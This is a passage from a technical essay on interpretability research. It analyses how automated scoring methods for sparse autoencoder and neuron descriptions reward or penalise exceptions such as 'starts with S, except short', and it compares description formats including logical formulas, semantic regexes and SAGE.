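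Here $a_{st}$ is the feature's activation at token $t$ of text $s$, $\hat{a}_{st}$ is the judge's prediction, and a bar marks an average over all tokens. Perfect predictions give 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations give about 0.

Simulation is expensive because it predicts token by token. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that it cost $4,700 per million features with a small commercial model, compared with $125 for either of two newer scores, detection and fuzzing.

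In detection, the judge reads whole snippets and answers whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. EleutherAI's original version used 50 snippets on which the feature fires, five from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 20 random snippets on which it doesn't. The score is balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\Pr[\text{judge answers yes} \mid \text{feature fires}] + \Pr[\text{judge answers no} \mid \text{feature silent}]\bigr)$$

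Fuzzing uses the same formula, but some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the judge classifies the marks as correctly or incorrectly placed. In EleutherAI's version, the feature fires somewhere in all 70 snippets. In 50 of them the marks are on the tokens where it fires, and in 20 they are on randomly chosen tokens where it doesn't. A missing exception can lower this score only if a snippet contains both an exceptional word and a word that activates the feature, and a random mark lands on the exceptional word. Even then the score might not fall, because EleutherAI found that its judge was very bad at recognising the wrongly marked snippets.

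In generation scoring, a language model writes texts that fit the description, and researchers count how many of them activate the feature. The share that do is a direct estimate of the description's precision. EleutherAI had a model write ten texts for each of 300 descriptions, and for many descriptions none of the ten activated the feature. The model may have written poor examples, or the descriptions may have left out necessary context.

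Paulo and colleagues later added intervention scoring, which rates how well people or models can interpret what happens to the output when researchers change a feature. It suits features that are hard to describe by their inputs, but it doesn't test when a feature fires.

### One exception in 10,000 tokens

Suppose a collection has 10,000 tokens, of which 1,000 start with S. A feature fires on 980 of those. It is silent on the other 20, which are all the word "short", and on the 9,000 tokens that start with something else. Now take three descriptions: "starts with S", "starts with S, except 'short'", and "starts with S, except 'small'". The collection also contains "small" 20 times, and the feature fires every time, so the last exception is false. If a judge applies each description perfectly to every token, the results are:

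| Measure | No exception | Correct exception | False exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.980 |
| F1 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.980 |
| Correlation | 0.989 | 1 | 0.977 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.999 | 1 | 0.989 |

Adding a correct exception to a description raises its F1 and correlation about as much as adding a false one lowers them. But a false exception lowers balanced accuracy about nine times as much as a correct one raises it, because balanced accuracy divides the 20 errors on "short" by the 9,020 silent tokens and the 20 errors on "small" by the 980 firing tokens.

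This gives a describer a strong reason to leave exceptions out. Let $f$ be the share of tokens on which the feature fires, and suppose the describer thinks that a possible exception is correct with probability $q$. A correct exception that covers $m$ of $N$ tokens adds $m/2N(1-f)$ to balanced accuracy, and a false one of the same size subtracts $m/2Nf$. Adding the exception raises the expected score only if

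$$\frac{q}{1-f} > \frac{1-q}{f}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad q > 1-f.$$

In the example, the describer has to be more than 90.2% sure. A typical SAE feature fires on less than 0.01% of contexts, so for such a feature the describer has to be more than 99.99% sure. Under F1, being about 50% sure is enough.

Real tests use small samples, which makes the problem worse. If a test includes 50 random silent tokens, the chance that at least one of them is "short" is

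$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{20}{9020}\right)^{50} \approx 0.105.$$

So in about nine tests out of ten, the descriptions with and without the correct exception get the same score. In the tenth, the description with the exception usually scores 0.01 higher, but it loses that lead if its longer wording makes the judge reject one more of the 50 firing tokens. If matching words made up only one token in 10,000 and 2% of them were exceptions, only about one test of this size in 10,000 would include an exception. The false exception is much easier to catch, because a sample of 50 firing tokens includes "small" about 64% of the time, however rare the feature is.

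With random sampling, a description can therefore score higher for separating the feature's usual inputs from unrelated text and lower for being too narrow. Getting the exceptions right adds almost nothing to its score.

Omitting the exception lowers the score much more when the test includes close negatives, which are silent inputs that resemble firing ones. Suppose the silent half of the test consists of the 20 occurrences of "short" and 20 random tokens. A judge using the description without the exception is wrong about half of the silent tokens, so balanced accuracy falls from 0.999 to $\frac{1}{2}(1 + \frac{1}{2}) = 0.75$. Adding the correct exception raises it to 1.

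But this test is distorted too. The describer now gains 0.25 by adding the correct exception and loses only 0.01 by adding a false one, so adding any exception with more than about a 4% chance of being correct raises its expected score. A score of 0.75 is also misleadingly low for a description that is right about 98% of the words it covers.

Generation does better than random sampling here. If a model writes ten S words, choosing each as often as it occurs in the collection, there is an 18% chance that "short" is among them. That chance doesn't fall as the feature gets rarer, because every generated word fits the description. However, a model asked for examples will probably write typical ones, just as someone asked to name a few birds seldom mentions penguins. EleutherAI makes a similar point about the feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Given the description "stop", the model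 might write only sentences that contain "don't stop", and the description would look precise.

### Which measures notice a description that is too broad

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by damaging correct descriptions and checking whether the score fell. They used neurons in vision and language models, and labels that record which inputs contain each concept. The missing-labels test removed a random half of the concept's labels, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test doubled the number of labels by adding new ones at random, as if the description were too broad. A measure passed a test if its score dropped by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons, and also for over 90% of idealised neurons that match their concepts exactly.

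Five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that both match the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either). Balanced accuracy passed the missing-labels test, where it dropped for 98.65% of real neurons, but failed the extra-labels test, where it dropped for only 53.67%.

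Balanced accuracy barely drops when a description is too broad, because the feature doesn't fire on most inputs. If a feature fires on a share $f$ of inputs, a description that covers all of them plus an equal number of others lowers balanced accuracy by $f/(2(1-f))$, which exceeds 0.001 only if $f$ is above about 0.2%. For a feature that fires on 0.01% of inputs, such a description would lower balanced accuracy by only 0.00005, but it would lower F1 from 1 to 0.67.

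A good measure can also fail because of how the inputs are sampled. Correlation passed on a random sample of inputs but failed when half of the sample was inputs that activated the neuron most strongly, as in OpenAI's simulation test. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 for neuron descriptions with very high simulation scores. Sampling matters as much for neurons whose function is known, such as those that output an image classifier's answer. For these neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation on a random sample did best of all the measures at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for F1 and 0.80 for balanced accuracy. Correlation on the skewed sample reached only 0.66.

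Leaving out an exception adds wrong labels, as the extra-labels test does, and including a false exception removes correct ones, as the missing-labels test does, but both errors change far fewer labels than the tests do. In the S example, the extra-labels test would add 980 wrong labels, while leaving out "short" adds 20. Passing is therefore a minimum requirement, because a measure that doesn't detect a description twice as broad as it should be won't detect one that is 2% too broad. A measure that passes might still miss the smaller error.

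F1 passes and does reflect the 2% in the table above, falling by 0.010. But calculating it requires the judge's answers for a representative sample of inputs. If the exceptions make up two tokens per million, a random sample needs about 10 million tokens to include 20 of them. Researchers can run a small model on that much text to record where a feature fires, but having a language model judge all of it for every feature would cost far too much.

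### Scores that don't depend on the description

Chen found a more basic problem in the fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their descriptions and scores. The software marks more tokens in snippets on which the feature doesn't fire (silent snippets) than in those on which it does (firing snippets), 3.6 on average against 1.9. A stored test has 20 firing snippets and five silent ones. In a firing snippet, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 of the highest in that snippet. In a silent snippet, it marks the average number of active tokens per firing snippet, rounded up. That average is higher because it also counts active tokens below the 0.3 cutoff.

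One can therefore get most answers right by counting marks. Chen's rule is to answer "no" if a snippet has the number of marks used for silent snippets and "yes" otherwise. On 1,001 stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. The rule had one unfair advantage because Chen supplied the number of marks used for silent snippets. A version without this information still beat the language models on 500 new GPT-2 features, by 0.902 to 0.844, in a preregistered test. On a small set of Gemma features, the result was unclear.

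OpenAI's simulation data have a different weakness. Each neuron's set mixes the texts that activate it most with random ones, so a judge can score well by predicting which texts are active without knowing which tokens are. Chen separates the two with an identity:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat{B})}\; r_{\text{inside}} + \sqrt{B\hat{B}}\; r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $B$ is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between texts, and $\hat{B}$ is the same share for the predictions. The first term is the contribution from inside the texts, where $r_{\text{inside}}$ is the correlation after subtracting each text's average. The second is the contribution from differences between texts, where $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between those averages. Predicting each text's average activation for every one of its tokens would score exactly $\sqrt{B}$. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, that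 score averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160.

Exceptions can affect either term. If "short" appears in a text with many other S words, correctly predicting that the feature is inactive on "short" improves only the first term. An exception for a whole kind of text, such as "except in source code", mostly affects the second. If the two terms are pooled into a single score, noise in one can hide an improvement in the other.

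Chen claims that a score of 0.84 on these tests is little evidence that a description is good, but doesn't conclude that published comparisons are wrong. Judges don't necessarily use the shortcuts in the data. When Chen gave silent snippets the same pattern of marks as firing ones, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of one of the original judges, a Llama model, changed by only 0.001. Chen also found no clear evidence that the shortcuts change which features rank highest, although that test covered only 49 features and might have missed a real effect.

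On a well-built test, an automated score does depend on the description. Chen built new tests from ordinary web text, cut at random so that position gave no clues, and scored them with a commercial model called Jev. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features, and the real description did better for 46 of the 49 features. With an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters in place of Jev, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019. Most of Jev's score came from differences within texts, so Jev wasn't just picking out the texts where a feature was active.

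But a shuffled description is wrong about almost everything. In the S example, replacing "starts with S" with "legal clauses" would lower balanced accuracy from 0.999 to about 0.5, roughly 450 times the effect of leaving out "short". A score can easily distinguish real descriptions from shuffled ones and still be unable to distinguish a description with a correct exception from one without it.

Some quite large differences don't show up in automated scores either. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often score about as well as SAEs trained on real ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for SAEs with some parts frozen at random values, which scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A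 high score is therefore poor evidence that a feature, or an exception to it, reflects anything the model has learned. The descriptions could still be accurate. For example, a feature of a random network might fire reliably on one word, and a description that names the word would be correct.

Noise also makes small improvements hard to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin reran a standard set of SAE benchmarks on the same SAE with different random seeds. Two of the benchmarks were so unreliable that Chanin advises against using them, and the rest varied more than researchers had assumed. Chanin tested measures of SAE quality in general, but the same check is easy to apply to descriptions. If rescoring one description with a new sample moves its score by 0.02, a gain of 0.01 from an added exception can't be distinguished from noise.

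### Finding harder negatives

People can see many faults in descriptions from standard pipelines. *Automating interpretability with agents 2* checked descriptions of the first 50 features of a Gemma-2 SAE by hand and found that 38% failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, some were false, some described the input when the feature was about the output, and some were correct but unreadable. We can't tell from this how many of the broad ones lacked an exception and how many needed a narrower definition.

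In published examples, the better way to correct a label is often to narrow it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit this label did not activate the feature, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Generating texts from the labels exposed both errors easily, because nearly all text that fits the labels fails to activate the features. This method is much less likely to catch an exception that covers 2% of cases.

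Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automated descriptions tend to be too broad and to leave out some of a feature's meanings. They searched for close negatives, which are sentences that don't activate a feature but are similar to ones that do. They found that testing descriptions on these sentences exposed biases in existing methods.

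They also proposed descriptions made of structured components, and a tree-based method that refines a description over several rounds. Both improved the descriptions. This gives some support to the view that one sentence is too little, but it isn't direct evidence for defaults. Components joined by "or" can record that a feature has several meanings. Recording an exception also requires a way to show that one component overrides another.

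The best way to search for close negatives depends on the feature. For Friedman and colleagues' web-address feature, which "twitter" suppresses, searching for similar text would find other web addresses, including some Twitter addresses. For a feature that fires on words starting with S, sentences with a similar meaning may not contain any S words, so a test made from them could contain many close negatives without ever including "short".

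EleutherAI tried using the SAE to find negatives instead. It picked features whose decoder directions were similar to the tested feature's, and used texts on which those other features fire. This should work well for absorption, since a feature that takes over some of a general feature's cases also has part of the general feature's direction. But similar features often fire together, and a text on which the tested feature also fires isn't a negative. EleutherAI's version didn't deal with this thoroughly, so a tester would need to check that the tested feature doesn't fire on any of the texts.

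The most direct way to find exceptions is to collect inputs that match the description, run the model on them, and keep those on which the feature does not activate. Each of these is either an exception or an error in the description. The main effort is in finding matching inputs, but a simple search is enough for a description like "starts with S", and a language model can write candidates for others.

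### Searching for counterexamples

Other researchers had identified "reasoning features" by looking for features that fire more on worked solutions than on ordinary text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* took the 100 best candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and actively searched for cases where the description "reasoning feature" did not fit.

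The researchers started by inserting a few of a feature's favourite words into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, this was enough to raise the activations of 45% to 90% of the candidates significantly. They then took up to 20 of the remaining features from each of the main combinations and gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examples of what activated them. For each feature, it went through up to ten rounds of the following steps:

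- Propose a hypothesis about the pattern of words or structure that the feature detects.
- Write texts without reasoning that contain this pattern. These count as counterexamples if the activation is more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples.
- Paraphrase the reasoning samples so that the reasoning stays but the wording changes. These count if the activation falls below 5% of that highest value.
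- Stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

For the description "fires on reasoning", texts without reasoning that activate the feature are failures of recall, and paraphrases that don't activate it are failures of precision. Only the paraphrases could be exceptions. Someone who favours defaults might argue that "normally fires on reasoning" is still true despite three such paraphrases, since a default allows exceptions. The search alone can't refute this, because it stops after three successes and so doesn't measure how often the description fails.

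The pattern of the failures is a better guide. Suppose the feature does not fire on reasoning that lacks certain phrases, but does fire on those phrases when there is no reasoning. The description "fires on phrases that introduce a step-by-step explanation" predicts both results. "Reasoning, except where it lacks such phrases" predicts only the first, and the exception might cover most of the reasoning that people write.

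The same procedure would work well for searching for real exceptions. The language model would write texts that match the general rule, varying one condition at a time to look for one under which the feature stops activating. The thresholds would need to be chosen carefully, because the study counts a text that reduces a feature to a fifth of its highest activation as neither a success nor a failure, and such partial suppression may be common.

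### What a score for exceptions would need

To test "A, except B", a scorer needs two groups of inputs: those that match A but not B, and those that match both. For "starts with S, except 'short'", the feature fires on 100% of the first group and 0% of the second. For the false exception "small", the rates are 98% and 100%. An exception can also be too wide. If 100 of the S words have five letters, including "short", then "except five-letter words" gives 100% and 80%. The difference between the two rates is a simple measure of whether an exception is correct, and doesn't depend on how rare the feature is. The samples can be fairly small. If a feature doesn't fire on any of 20 inputs chosen at random from the second group, we can be 95% confident that it fires on less than 14% of that group.

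The scorer should then weight each group by how common it is. Suppose a test has 50 ordinary S words and 20 occurrences of "short". If ordinary words make up 98% of S words in the collection and "short" makes up 2%, the description without the exception gets a weighted precision of 0.98. This is correct, even though "short" makes up more than a quarter of the test. Weighting this test keeps the exception from being nearly invisible, as it is under random sampling, and avoids the exaggerated penalty that close negatives produce. It also shows when an exception isn't worth adding. If the extra clause leads the judge to reject one of the 50 ordinary words by mistake, the weighted loss is 0.0196, which almost cancels the gain of 0.02.

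Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing any description on data that wasn't used to write it. Exceptions need this more than most descriptions do, because they are easy to find by chance. Suppose a feature is silent at random on 20% of the inputs that match its description, and a describer tries 100 possible exceptions on three inputs each. The chance that the feature is silent on all three inputs for at least one of these exceptions is $1 - (1 - 0.2^3)^{100}$, or about 55%.

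A false exception is also a useful control. By Chen's standard, a score is evidence about a description only if it beats every rule that ignores the description and the score of a shuffled description does not. To test an exception in a similar way, one can keep the general rule, replace "except 'short'" with something equally plausible, such as "except 'small'", and score the new description on the same inputs. This control matters because any "except" clause might make a judge more inclined to answer "no", which would raise the score on a test with many close negatives whether or not the exception was true.

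A measure that doesn't involve descriptions can help find candidates for exceptions. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines how reliably a feature fires on texts similar to those that activate it, and treats absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity. A feature that often fails to fire on such texts is a good place to look for exceptions, while one that rarely fails probably doesn't need any.

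Finally, a judge who can answer only "yes" or "no" has no way to use the word "normally". "Fires if and only if the word starts with S" and "normally fires on words that start with S" lead to the same answers and so to the same score. To tell them apart, the judge has to give probabilities. One standard way to score these is log loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the judge gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. For the 1,000 S words in the example, and with invented probabilities that fit each description, the results would be:

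| Description | Judge's probability that the feature fires | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Fires if and only if the word starts with S" | 0.999 for every S word | 0.139 |
| "Normally fires on words that start with S" | 0.98 for every S word | 0.098 |
| "Normally fires on words that start with S, except 'short'" | 0.001 for "short", 0.999 for the rest | 0.001 |
| "Normally fires on words that start with S, except 'small'" | 0.001 for "small", 0.999 for the rest | 0.277 |

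The description with the correct exception now scores far better than the one with only "normally", and the one with the false exception scores worst. "Normally" gets some credit because it allows for exceptions, but only if the judge knows that it means about 98%, which the description would have to state.

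## Comparisons of description formats

Several research groups have tested whether feature descriptions work better in a different format. They have tried logical formulas, a notation modelled on programmers' search patterns, descriptions revised by experiment, and lists of separate concepts. Only the logical formulas, the oldest of these formats, have an operator for exclusions.

### Logical formulas for vision neurons

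Network Dissection, an early method, labelled each neuron in an image model with the single concept that best matched where it fired. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended it to formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They studied a scene-recognition network, using images whose pixels people had labelled with concepts from a set of 1,105. A neuron counted as firing on a pixel if its activation there was in its top 0.5%. They scored each formula by intersection over union (IoU), counted in pixels.

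An exclusion can raise the IoU even if it removes some pixels on which the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 pixels and "water" covers 120, with 60 in common. Together they cover 160 pixels, so the IoU is 60/160, or 0.375. If 40 of the water pixels are blue and the neuron fires on only 5 of those, "water AND NOT blue" covers 80 pixels. The neuron fires on 55 of them, so the IoU rises to 55/125, or 0.44. Mu and Andreas found a real neuron whose best short formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

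There are far too many formulas to try, so the method uses beam search. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of those to every other concept in every permitted way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

Network Dissection labelled one neuron, unit 106, "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for the same neuron has an IoU of 0.17. It joins eight kinds of sports ground with OR, then adds "AND NOT football field" and "AND NOT railing". It probably needs eight terms because the dataset has no general concept for sports grounds. In English, most of the formula can be written as "sports grounds, except football fields", which is a default with an exception.

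Average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. This 68% gain is weak evidence for exceptions. The best score is almost certain to rise when longer formulas are allowed, because the shorter ones remain available. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that extra length can raise IoU artificially. They also found that most of the formulas this method produces join concepts with OR. When Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand, 88 had a meaningful formula, and only 10 of those had the form "one thing AND NOT another".

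The formulas can also express exceptions to exceptions. Mu and Andreas applied their method to a language model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. One neuron fires if the first sentence contains "man" and the second does not, or if the second contains "eating". It does not fire if the first sentence contains "woman", but fires anyway if the second contains "dancing". "Dancing" overrides "woman" because later clauses in the formula take priority, whereas in an inheritance network the narrower class takes priority.

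### Exceptions with the wrong scope

La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and found a formula for each range. Across all five ranges, about 85% of the neurons they inspected fired for unrelated concepts, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found by looking only at the highest activations. An exclusion that holds in the top range may therefore fail at lower activations. In the lowest range, the search often returned a formula such as "black OR blue OR grey", as it did for untrained networks. La Rosa and colleagues call these formulas "default labels", meaning labels the search returns when activations are random, not rules that have exceptions.

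Beam search cannot undo an early choice. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces a slower search that always finds the best formula of a given length. On images whose concepts overlap, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of the neurons in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. The formulas that differed between the two searches often contained AND or AND NOT. The better ones improved the fit only slightly, for example from an average IoU of 0.073 to 0.077 in the first network, so a formula can contain a wrong exclusion and still fit almost as well as the best one.

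Sometimes two descriptions with different exceptions fit the data equally well. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron doesn't fire on ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no examples of these, so it can't support that part of the exception. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU and limits the exception to flowers. La Rosa and Gilpin reasonably prefer this version, but it also makes an untested prediction, that the neuron would fire on a ball pit in a dining room. Before writing "A, except B", a describer should check that the data contain inputs that are both A and B.

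Their formulas also can't express every nested exception. They add one concept at a time with OR, AND or AND NOT, and no such formula with three concepts fits the invented capital-city feature. For example, "(Capital AND NOT government) OR headline" also covers headlines that mention no capital. Mu and Andreas allow a formula to begin with NOT, so they could write "((NOT government) OR headline) AND capital". But beam search would probably never reach it, because "NOT government" covers nearly every input and would score close to zero at the first step.

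### A structured language for text features

Programmers search text with regular expressions, which are compact patterns for strings of characters. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a similar notation for features of language models. It has three basic units, called primitives, and several modifiers that combine or restrict them:

| Component | Example | What it matches |
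|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | the exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "blue" in "a blue state", but not in "blue skies" |
| Sequence | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | a time followed by "p.m." |

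Two more modifiers allow alternatives ("and" or "or") and optional parts.

They tested the notation on 100 SAE features per layer from GPT-2 small and from two sets of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, one with about 16,000 features per SAE and the other with about 65,000. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, wrote and judged the descriptions. The better of the two natural-language methods was max-acts, based on the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. Each cell below gives the semantic regex score, then the max-acts score.

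| Score | GPT-2 | Gemma, 16,000 features | Gemma, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.45 |
| Detection | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
| Fuzzing | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
| Responsiveness | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.79 |
| Purity | 0.66 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.37 / 0.52 | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.28 / 0.40 |

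Clarity measures whether texts written from the description activate the feature more than random texts do. Responsiveness and purity, like detection, measure how well the description separates texts that activate the feature from random ones. Faithfulness measures whether the description fits what the model writes when researchers strengthen the feature.

Boggust and colleagues' conclusion that semantic regexes are about as accurate as natural language is generous. Semantic regexes scored lower than max-acts, a natural-language method, in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 0.19. A statistical test with a 5% margin showed that they were no worse in only five: clarity on all three sets, detection on GPT-2, and responsiveness on the larger Gemma set. They did better against token-act-pair, the other natural-language method, beating it on clarity on all three sets and on several other scores.

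The notation may not explain the whole gap. GPT-4o-mini was given only a short definition of the notation and a few examples, and it sometimes made grammatical errors. It was also given ten activating texts per feature for semantic regexes, but twenty for max-acts. A larger model, GPT-4o, didn't close the gap on a sample of GPT-2 features, where purity was 0.74 for semantic regexes and 0.86 for max-acts.

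Semantic regexes have a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for max-acts descriptions. For example, one max-acts description begins "The presence of the sequence 54 indicating a year, time, or numeric reference", while the semantic regex is `[:symbol 54:]`. But token-act-pair descriptions are also in English and have a median of only 55 characters, so most of the length of max-acts descriptions comes from how the method prompts for them, not from the use of English.

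To measure consistency, Boggust and colleagues generated five descriptions of the same feature from different samples of its activating texts. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, token-act-pair descriptions 12.2% and max-acts descriptions never. This test counts a paraphrase as a different description, so it favours short formats with a fixed vocabulary. Still, identical wording lets researchers find duplicate features by comparing text.

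### What people did with the descriptions

Boggust and colleagues also tested the descriptions on 24 AI experts from their own organisation. They chose 12 GPT-2 features for which both the semantic regex and the max-acts description were accurate. Each participant saw three descriptions of each kind, all of different features. For each description, the participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss.

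This task suits descriptions with exceptions, because the reader has to invent a near miss, which is text that resembles the feature's positive examples but doesn't activate the feature. For example, someone who understood the capital-city feature could write "Washington said on Tuesday".

Participants did as well or better with the semantic regex on 9 of the 12 features. This is weak evidence, because only six people on average saw each description, and if the two formats were equally good and there were no ties, semantic regexes would still win on at least nine features about 7% of the time. Boggust and colleagues meant the study mainly to show how people interpret the two formats, and it is more informative about that.

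One feature fires on variants of "expected to". Its natural-language description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One participant therefore offered a near miss about not knowing what "expected to" means, but it strongly activated the feature. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, leaves out this distracting detail. In Boggust and colleagues' slides about the study, a successful near miss is "She's expecting in November", which contains a form of "expect" but no "to" after it.

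Short descriptions sometimes did worse. For example, one feature activates on days of the week in full sentences. Given `[:field days of the week:]`, many participants wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The natural-language description mentioned "specific events", and participants who read it wrote longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly. Shortening a description to make room for exceptions could remove useful context in the same way.

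### Structure without exceptions

The published language has no operator for exceptions. Its context modifier restricts a pattern to a setting, but nothing in the grammar cancels a match. A writer could name a context "place, not government", but the exception would then be ordinary English inside a label, and the notation doesn't define how it interacts with other rules.

A semantic regex for the capital-city feature would probably join two positive cases, capital names used for a place and capital names in headlines. In the invented collection, it would match exactly the inputs on which the feature fires. But on "Washington won in overtime", it would predict that the feature does not fire, because "Washington" means a team, not a place, while the default description predicts that the feature normally fires there. Avoiding negation can therefore change what a description predicts.

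None of the 12 features in the user study had a description with an exception. The automated tests compared activating texts with random texts, and random texts rarely reveal exceptions. So the results give some support to structured descriptions, but none to defaults in particular.

Boggust and colleagues designed the language after looking at thousands of features, and kept adding components until it could describe all the ones they examined. They could still have missed exceptions, because they looked for recurring patterns in what activates features, and texts that activate a feature don't show what suppresses it. The GPT-2 feature that fires at the end of web addresses but not after "twitter" would look like a simple sequence in such a survey.

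Boggust and colleagues counted the components in each semantic regex and found that descriptions become longer and more abstract in later layers. If the language had an exception operator, researchers could also count exceptions and check whether they become more common in later layers, as the distractors behind absence rules do.

### Descriptions revised by experiment

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps descriptions in English but changes how a language model arrives at them. It starts with several hypotheses about what activates an SAE feature. For each hypothesis, it writes a test text, runs the text through the model that contains the feature, and measures the activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or designs another test to find out why the prediction failed. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses into one description.

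SAGE was compared with standard descriptions from Neuronpedia's pipeline on ten features from each of four layers in three models, using GPT-5 for both. Generative accuracy is a generation score that counts a sentence only if it activates the feature to at least half of the feature's highest known activation. SAGE scored higher on it in all twelve layers, with 0.97 against 0.75 in one Gemma layer and 0.67 against 0.12 in one layer of GPT-OSS-20b. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on texts held back from the explainer. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 for the standard descriptions and from 0.65 to 0.83 for SAGE, which showed no gain in one layer. These smaller gains matter because generative accuracy, like precision, doesn't penalise a description for being too narrow.

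In one of SAGE's published examples, Neuronpedia had described a feature as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't". As with Gao and colleagues' "stop" feature, narrowing the description is better than adding an exception, because the exception would cover most of the cases in the rule.

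Some descriptions name inputs that don't activate the feature. For example, one feature fires on programming constructs that lock shared data, and its description adds that ordinary uses of "lock" and the name "Sherlock" don't activate it. These aren't strictly exceptions, because the default covers only programming constructs. A careful reader would make the same predictions without the addition, but it warns less careful readers about the most likely mistake.

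Another description, for a feature that fires on "amnesty", reads "lowercase common-noun event; not 'Amnesty International'". This is closer to a default with an exception, but it gives the same limit twice, because "lowercase common-noun" already excludes the organisation's name. The name would be an exception if the rule were "fires on the word 'amnesty'".

Of the eleven example features that Han and colleagues present, three have descriptions that name specific inputs that don't activate the feature, and none clearly has a general rule with an exception that overrides it. The examples are too few and too carefully chosen to show how often SAGE would find such an exception. But its method is well suited to looking for them, because its prompts include instructions to form a hypothesis about what might not activate the feature and to run at least one negative control, a test where the feature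 should be silent. A describer could keep the whole procedure and, when a test fails, check whether the failure covers a small, nameable part of the rule or most of it, adding an exception to the description only in the first case.

### Several concepts per feature

Most methods still give each neuron a single description, as Feldhus and Kopf note in their survey. Newer formats that allow several descriptions are mostly meant for features with more than one meaning.

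*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 texts that strongly activate a feature, sorts them into five groups by meaning and has a language model describe each group. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had labelled as possibly having one meaning received descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. In tests on GPT-2 XL, the best description for each feature separated matching texts from other texts with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, but the average over all five was only 0.65. When the descriptions were shuffled between features, the best scored 0.65 and the average was 0.52. Picking the best of five therefore gives a fairly good score even when all five belong to other features, and many of the real descriptions are weak. PRISM also uses only texts that activate the feature, so it has no evidence for writing exceptions.

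*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) split a draft description into separate conditions, merged similar ones and revised each in up to five rounds, keeping the wording that best predicted the neuron's activations. It found about five concepts per neuron in a Llama model and two or three in Gemma and Qwen models. Revision raised the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. The unrevised versions had the same number of concepts, so this gain comes from better wording and doesn't show that splitting a description helps.

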